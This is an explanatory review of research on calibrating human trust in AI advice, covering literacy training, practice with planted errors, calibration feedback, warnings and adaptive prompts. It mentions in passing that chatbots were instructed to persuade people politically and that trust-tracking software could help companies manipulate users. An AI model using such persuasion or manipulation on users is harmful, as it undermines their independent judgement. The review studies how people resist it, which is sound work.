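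Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Students whose accuracy rose or fell reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Apparently, students could tell that the AI had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. Because the study had no group that skipped the lecture, it is impossible to know whether the lecture made harmful changes less common.

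### More discerning, warier or more confident

Several surveys appear to support the idea that AI literacy makes people discerning. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study in which people who knew more about AI tended to show less overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 study of clinicians who chose treatments with AI recommendations. Those who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the recommended treatment than those who were "extremely familiar".

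These comparisons are weak evidence that courses help. People who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more experienced in the task, and either could explain their better judgement. The figure for clinicians measures agreement with the AI, so on its own it can't show whether they were judging its advice well or were just wary of it.

The training experiments provide more evidence of wariness than of better-calibrated trust. Puppart and Aru's pupils rejected more correct advice, and LLMimic made people harder to persuade even for a good cause. Koyuturk and colleagues' sycophancy training changed some of GPT-4o's advice but did not measurably improve people's final rankings. The French workshop is the most hopeful case because its pupils asked more questions and scored slightly higher, but it was not randomised.

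Another concern is that AI literacy makes people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. The study compared people who already differed in literacy, so it doesn't show that a course would have this effect. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, pupils who read the full text were no more confident in their answers than the others.

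Short general courses probably produce wariness because they teach people only that AI makes mistakes, which gives them a reason to doubt every answer but no way to decide which answers to doubt more. The student in the earlier example would have got far more answers right if she had known that the AI was reliable on arithmetic but not on local rules. In 2021, Chiang and Yin gave people this kind of information by warning them where the AI did worse.

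Puppart and Aru draw a similar lesson from their results, recommending that courses also cover AI's strengths and the tasks on which it is reliable. This advice still needs testing, and specific lessons go out of date. A course that used GPT-4o's failures to teach people to expect mistakes in school mathematics could lead them to reject correct answers from a newer model. Teaching people to keep a record of the answers they have checked may stay useful for longer than teaching them a list of current weaknesses.

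### Training duties in the EU AI Act

Employers in the European Union can't wait for better evidence, because Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires organisations that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty applies to organisations of any size in any sector, including those that use general chatbots.

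The current wording comes from a July 2026 amendment. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment kept the duty but clarified that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, a change that AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) calls pragmatic. It also moved the deadlines for many duties on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

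Organisations can choose the form and content of the training, but they have to take account of what their staff already know, how those staff will use the AI and whom it will affect. The law does not require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the particular systems in use and the needs of each role, with refresher courses as the technology changes. It also advises employers to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed.

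The regulator recommends checking whether training has met its objectives, but Article 4 does not require a test of whether staff can tell right advice from wrong, so an employer could probably comply with a course that mainly made people warier. The duty also covers only people who operate AI for an organisation. A pharmacy has to support the AI literacy of staff who use a chatbot to answer questions about drug interactions, but nobody has to train a patient on warfarin who asks the same chatbot at home.

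## Training by practice, feedback and planted errors

A trainee pharmacist can learn from a lecture that chatbots make mistakes. A lecture is less useful for learning how often chatbots make them, which questions they get wrong, or how far she can trust her own feeling that an answer looks right. She can learn these things by judging many answers and finding out each time whether she judged correctly.

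Trainers can reveal the correct answer after every case, make the system fail on purpose, or teach people to assign more accurate probabilities to their judgements. The evidence for these designs is uneven. One of the clearest experiments on planted failures dates from 2008, and most research on probability training didn't involve AI.

### Practice with the correct answers revealed

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after every trial. Some everyday tasks provide similar feedback, such as programming, where code either runs or fails. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial or dietary advice comes late, and that some historical and political questions are never settled. A trainer can avoid both problems by choosing cases with known answers.

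Such feedback can teach people about an AI. It made Jones and colleagues' students less willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong, and it taught Li and Steyvers's participants to discount an overconfident AI. It is less clear whether feedback also teaches people how sure to be of their own judgements. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) distinguish *outcome feedback*, which gives the correct answers and a total score, from *performance feedback*, which compares a person's results with what they expected. Performance feedback might show a trainee, for example, that she was 90% sure of each of 20 answers but got only 14 right.

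Several of the studies that Kelly and Mandel cite found that performance feedback improved calibration. Outcome feedback had mixed results and sometimes turned overconfidence into underconfidence. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who get prompt feedback on their judgements, are very well calibrated. But feedback based on a scoring rule did not improve calibration in experiments with 610 and 871 people (Martin and Mandel, 2025, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*).

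Practice without correction can do harm. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The more common of two colours decided the diagnosis. Half the students, chosen at random, got advice from a simulated AI that was right on 50 of 60 samples but wrong on all ten samples of one kind. Nobody told them which answers were right. When they later worked without the AI, they still made more errors on that kind of sample than students who had never received its advice.

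### Making the system fail on purpose

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter then told them how well they had detected faults. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly.

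In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Each figure comes from only about ten people, but the difference was statistically significant. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the students who had only heard the warning had learned from the first miss.

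The training didn't protect students against false diagnoses. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students carried out the repair it suggested, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who chose the wrong repair had looked at every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was false.

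An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper produced the opposite pattern. The aid gave false diagnoses during training, and students later checked its diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people will rely on. Training people to use a chatbot would therefore mean planting omissions as well as false statements in its answers. A trainee who has practised only on false statements may not notice when a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for back pain without asking about blood thinners.

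The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that simple practice can't overcome complacency and training can't prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because planted failures reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it. The review also links complacency to doing several tasks at once, so practice in a quiet room may not prepare someone for a busy pharmacy.

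### Planted errors in AI training

Medical educators now recommend similar exercises with AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes that students find and correct faults planted in an AI system. Neither paper tests whether such practice works.

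Recent clinical experiments have used planted errors to measure reliance rather than to train people. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested in a simulated hospital whether clinicians would reject unsafe recommendations, such as a large increase in drugs that raise blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians real case notes, some with suggestions from autism-diagnosis software. When the software was wrong, trainees were wrong every time, while fully trained clinicians were right in two thirds of cases. These figures are very rough because only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions. They suggest that trainees need the most help, but can't show that practice would provide it.

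The evidence for classroom exercises has a similar gap. The University of Toronto's *Spot the Error* describes an activity in which students look for mistakes in AI-written text. Some said afterwards that they felt more confident about judging such text. People can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so a test on new texts would be better evidence.

### Learning caution from a cautious AI

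An AI can also give people an example of how sure to be. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. They showed 300 novices pictures of white blood cells and asked for the probability that each cell was a *blast*. Blasts are immature cells, and having too many of them is a sign of cancer.

Participants first saw 40 labelled examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. They judged another 100 cells, this time seeing an AI's prediction after each judgement instead of the answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus. The researchers compared the first stage with 120 of the judgements from the last stage.

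The AI, an image classifier, was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. Hegeman and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to each of three displays of the same predictions:

- The *cautious display* showed the classifier's original probabilities. They were less certain than its accuracy justified because it had learned from people's probability judgements.
- The *certain display* showed probabilities corrected to match the classifier's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
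- The *category display* showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

The table gives the calibration error, which here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the judgements were right, so a perfect score is zero.

| Display | AI's calibration error | People's error before | People's error after | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | +3.8 points |
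| Certain | 0.005 | 0.062 | Little change | +3.0 points |
| Category | – | 0.067 | Little change | +2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, even though it described the AI least accurately. The change from 0.063 to 0.041 means that the typical gap, found by taking square roots, fell from about 25 percentage points to 20.

Novices were right only about 70% of the time at first, but almost half of their probability judgements were at most 10% or at least 90%. The certain display suited an AI that was right 94% of the time, so it gave novices no reason to be less extreme. The cautious display was closer to the certainty that the novices' own accuracy justified.

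They mostly learned a general level of caution from it. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a log-odds formula like the one Li and Steyvers used, in which a slope of 1 means that people's certainty is neither too extreme nor too mild. The average slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55 with the cautious display. Ignoring a small overall bias, a stated 90% corresponded to an actual probability of about 65% before and about 77% afterwards.

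Discrimination barely improved because moving every judgement towards 50% does not change which cells seem more likely to be blasts. Someone who lowers all her 90% judgements to 75% is better calibrated but no better at telling the cells apart. To improve her discrimination, she would have to learn which cells deserve more doubt. The researchers tested for such learning by mathematically removing any general shift in certainty and checking whether the adjusted judgements had become more informative. They were only slightly more informative, and the group that saw no probabilities improved by about as much.

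A display that helps people decide now may therefore differ from one that teaches them to judge alone later. A pharmacist about to act on a chatbot's answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, and an artificially low figure could lead her to reject good advice. In a practice session, a figure adjusted to suit her own accuracy might teach her more. Hegeman and colleagues say the accurate probability should remain available and any altered figure should be identified as altered. The experiment covered one visual task in one session and measured people's confidence in their own judgements rather than their reliance on AI.

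### Training officials, analysts and forecasters

People can become more cautious after very little training. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials, mostly about current military, economic and political facts. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time.

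Friedman gave a random group of officials a short account of earlier participants' overconfidence, which took about two minutes to read. He then compared the officials' *Brier scores*. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. Officials who had read the account scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and lower certainty explained 91% of the improvement. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, so even among officials who had read the account, knowledge did not make up for overconfidence. These officials took the survey straight after reading, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

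Longer training can also work mainly by lowering confidence. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course used general-knowledge questions with outcome and performance feedback. The tests used different questions, all about city populations, and most analysts took the second test within a few days of the course.

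In one task, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow at first and improved after the course. In the other, they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, because underconfidence on the second task offset the remaining overconfidence on the first. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident rather than better at judging when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group.

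One exercise from the course could help people judge AI advice. A trainee who gives a chatbot's answer an 80% chance of being right imagines two ways to win $1,000. She can bet on the answer or spin a wheel that wins 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she thinks the answer is less likely to be right than she said, and should lower her estimate, and the wheel's odds with it, until she has no preference. She still needs feedback to find out whether her confidence is justified.

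The best evidence that probability training carries over to new questions comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study with more than 2,000 volunteers. Friedman reports that forecasters randomly assigned to a one-hour online course made significantly better forecasts than the others, and that the project found training methods with lasting benefits. But the volunteers were forecasting world events, so it is unknown whether the course would have helped them judge a chatbot's answers.

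### A sample practice session

These results suggest how a pharmacy might train staff who ask a chatbot about drug interactions. Suppose the pharmacy's records show that the chatbot gets 10% of these questions wrong.

| Stage | Cases | Wrong answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before training | 20 | 2 on average | None |
| Finding errors | 18 | 6, as trainees know | Correct answer after each case |
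| Realistic practice | 40 | 4 on average | Correct answer after each case, and a comparison of certainty with accuracy after every 20 |
| Test after training | 20 | 2 on average | None |
| Test a month later | 40 | 4 on average | None until the end |

For each practice case, the trainee writes down her own answer, reads the chatbot's, and estimates the chance that the chatbot is right. She then accepts its answer, rejects it or checks a leaflet. Half of the planted errors are false statements and half are missing warnings, and they appear in random places. Except in the error-finding stage, their number also varies between trainees, so that nobody can work out how many are left. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, shows that language models can now supply realistic cases, which once took a lot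 of work to write. A pharmacist would still need to check each case.

Trainees need some practice with frequent errors, because otherwise they would see too few to learn what errors look like. But too many can teach them the wrong error rate. Suppose an answer cites no source, and wrong answers lack a source three times as often as right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, the odds of an error start at 1 to 9. The missing source triples them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A trainee who had practised with errors in half the cases would start from even odds, reach 75%, and reject an answer that was probably right.

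*The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* describes a game for practising probability judgements and raises a similar concern. Most random statements about the world are false, so a game in which half are true might teach players to expect too many true ones. Too few errors early on can also mislead people into trusting too much. The Dratsch mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions specifically to build trust in its AI.

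The realistic stage comes second so that trainees finish with the right expectation of how often the AI errs. But four errors in 40 answers could come from a true error rate of anywhere from about 3% to 24%, so the trainer should also tell trainees the rate from the pharmacy's longer record.

All the tests use new cases. Two wrong answers from the AI are too few to judge one trainee by, but 30 trainees would meet about 60 between them, enough for a rough comparison with 30 others who attended a lecture of the same length. The later test matters because early gains may fade. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at recognising them.

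Half of the later test covers a new subject, such as children's doses, with a different chatbot. The trainer should tell trainees this chatbot's error rate in advance, so that the test measures their ability to spot errors rather than to guess how common errors are. In some cases, trainees see the chatbot's answer first, as they often would at work. Each test should also include easy questions that the chatbot almost never gets wrong. If trained staff start to doubt those answers too, they have probably become more cautious in general, like the intelligence analysts, without getting better at finding errors.

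## Warnings and prompts at the moment of use

A trainee pharmacist who learned last spring that a chatbot often leaves out drug warnings has to remember this while a customer is waiting. A message beside the chatbot's answer reminds her just as she decides. But if the pharmacy switches to a chatbot without the message, she may go back to her old habits. And if the message appears beside every answer, she may stop reading it, as many clinicians do with frequent medication warnings. Most experiments on such messages last a single session, so they don't show whether people still respond to the messages a month later.

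Designers have tried four main approaches: giving everyone the same warning, rating each answer, making people pause or answer first, and adapting the help to how much a person trusts the AI.

### General warnings

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after talking to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

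In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with 1,216 people. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no measurable difference.

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced this by about 2 points, or only about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because the two ways of averaging give different weight to each topic. The warnings worked, but the size of their effect is less certain than the interval suggests.

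People who read the warning did not lose significantly more trust in generative AI as a whole (0.8 points out of 100). Orchinik and Rand take this to suggest that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. This is weak evidence, because people's stated trust can stay the same while their reliance changes, as happened in Holland and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares.

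The experiments don't show whether the warning also weakened the effect of accurate arguments. The political questions had no agreed right answers, so Orchinik and Rand could not measure overreliance or underreliance. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals. The warning's effect did not vary significantly by topic or style of argument, so there is no sign that people resisted only the weaker arguments.

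The difference matters because chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. Suppose accurate and misleading conversations changed people's beliefs by the same amount. A warning that halved both effects would then do more good than harm only if most conversations were misleading. Orchinik and Rand leave this question to future research.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and to estimate the contents of two jars of chickpeas or jellybeans from pictures. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

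One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the AI might not know the full context. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last two columns show discrimination and criterion, calculated from the group averages.

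| Shown with the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The disclaimer appears to have done best, since people who saw it accepted less wrong advice and slightly more correct advice. Bo and colleagues scored each group by dividing the first column by the second, and the disclaimer significantly improved this score (*p* = 0.04). But this was the only significant improvement in 12 such comparisons across this task and the jars task, so it could easily be due to chance.

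Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that is even less encouraging, judging by its title, "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

A warning can also describe the limits of a particular system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the United Kingdom one of five introductions to a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions.

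The demonstration had a small and inconsistent effect. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust in the predictions with six measures of the model's performance. Seeing the demonstration, rather than no examples, significantly changed the gap between trust and performance on only three of the six. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right.

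Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But some of this difference may come from how the gap is calculated. If everyone gives a trust rating of about 70%, the gap will be larger for a set in which the model is right half the time than for one in which it is right 70% of the time, even if nobody notices how often the model is right.

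The study can't show whether the demonstration reduced overreliance or increased underreliance, because nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. People also saw the demonstration before the task rather than during it, and it gave them no way to tell which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

### Signals about a particular answer

A signal that varies from case to case can, in principle, show people which answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In their earlier trial, planted errors had lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 doctors, all trained to use language models, diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

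The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was the same for every patient. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for that recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

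According to the trial's registration, the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If the benchmark accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue was responsible, because every doctor saw both or neither. The benchmark figure might have made doctors warier of every recommendation, while the light might have helped them spot the incorrect ones. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one shown only the benchmark figure and one shown only the light.

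The average also combines the cues' effects on overreliance and underreliance. If the cues made no difference to the three cases with sound recommendations, the gain on the three with flawed ones must have been about 15 points. If doctors did 3 points worse on the sound cases because they doubted the recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones must have been about 18.

The light may work less well on errors that models make by themselves. Researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three models were not especially likely to share them, whereas models often share their natural errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and the light turns red on 10% of its right answers. If the light also turns red on 80% of the wrong answers, an answer without a red light has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. If it turns red on only 40% of them, the chance is 6.9%. A doctor who had learned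 to check less carefully when the light wasn't red would then miss more errors than she expected.

The highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment were also a signal about a particular answer, but a much rougher one, because a model may give a word a low probability even when the claim isn't doubtful, if several other words would have fitted equally well. On the logic questions, highlighting significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, from 56% to 38%. Acceptance of correct advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, but that difference could have been due to chance. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

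### Pauses and first answers

Some designs make people think before they accept advice, without giving them more information. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment with AI. Its analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time.

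Three forcing designs required people to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. The researchers found no significant differences among them. The table compares these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Design | AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | All questions: chose the right ingredient |
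|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people did no better overall. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore probably led to some underreliance too. People also tended to like and trust the AI least in the conditions where they did best on the questions it got wrong.

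Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among these people, a statistically significant drop, and from 50% to 37% among the others, which was not significant. But drops of 20 and 13 points are not clearly different from each other. A later experiment with 373 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), offers more support for the idea. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who enjoy demanding thought less.

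Hiding the AI's final answer is another way to make people think. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions from 56% to 37%. In the jar task, it made people less willing to use any advice. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, people who saw the full advice relied on it 91% of the time when it would help and 85% when it wouldn't. These figures fell to 67% and 57% among people who had to do the last calculation themselves. Their ability to tell when advice would help was about the same (discrimination scores of 0.30 and 0.26), and they took much longer.

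Forcing people to think about a particular weakness might work better than a delay alone. In a January 2026 paper, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step.

Everyone first judged how ready the AI's work was to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Finally, everyone gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

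People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who imagined a change. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between individuals and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower for people who looked for assumptions than for the control group. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that asking about assumptions was better than asking nothing.

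People's ratings were also a poor guide to what helped. The group that answered both sets of questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings but did not catch significantly more errors.

### Responding to a person's trust

Warnings and prompts shown to everyone also interrupt people who already rely on the AI sensibly. A system could instead intervene only when a person's trust seems too high or too low.

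The simplest warning tells people when they trust the advice too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions by uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, one group got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve how accurately people used the advice, counting both overreliance and underreliance. A display that revealed more about the automation improved accuracy and led to faster decisions. A reminder to check carefully probably doesn't help much when people can't tell what to look for.

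In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people information that depended on how much they trusted an AI. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 fictional patients. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their answer. They then learned whether they and the AI were right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

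These ratings predicted both kinds of error. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust had fallen below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's next answer, while people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason mostly used a simulated AI, but they also tested the method on science questions using Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024. That test had 30 people in each group.

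| At moments of low or high trust | No adaptive help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers | 58% | 68% |

Unlike most of the designs above, this one reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations, and people with high trust did worse when they always saw reasons against an overconfident AI's answers than when they had no help. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations lost faith in them after seeing many misleading ones.

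They also tested pauses without explanations. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance, and the message was untrue because the AI was doing no extra work.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The comparisons cover only moments when trust was low or high, but the help itself could change people's later trust, so the moments compared may have involved different kinds of people. Across all disagreements, the results still mostly favoured adaptive help, but by a smaller margin, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The explanations also came with a 15-second delay, which may account for some of their effect.

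In real use, the software would also have to estimate how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from each person's history, including how often the AI had been right. Their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method was good at detecting moments of high or low trust. Asking people to rate their trust after every answer would solve this problem, but they might soon tire of it. Software that tracks trust could also help a company manipulate its users, so Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users about the tracking.

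Whether high trust is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. The simulated AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was usually too high. If an AI is right 99% of the time, showing trusting users reasons to doubt its answers could lead them to reject good advice.

It might be better to compare a person's trust with the AI's record on the same kind of question. A pharmacist who kept the log of checked answers described earlier would have both figures. If she gave the chatbot's answers about children's doses a 90% chance of being right but only 70% were, the software could show her reasons for doubt on those questions and not on others.
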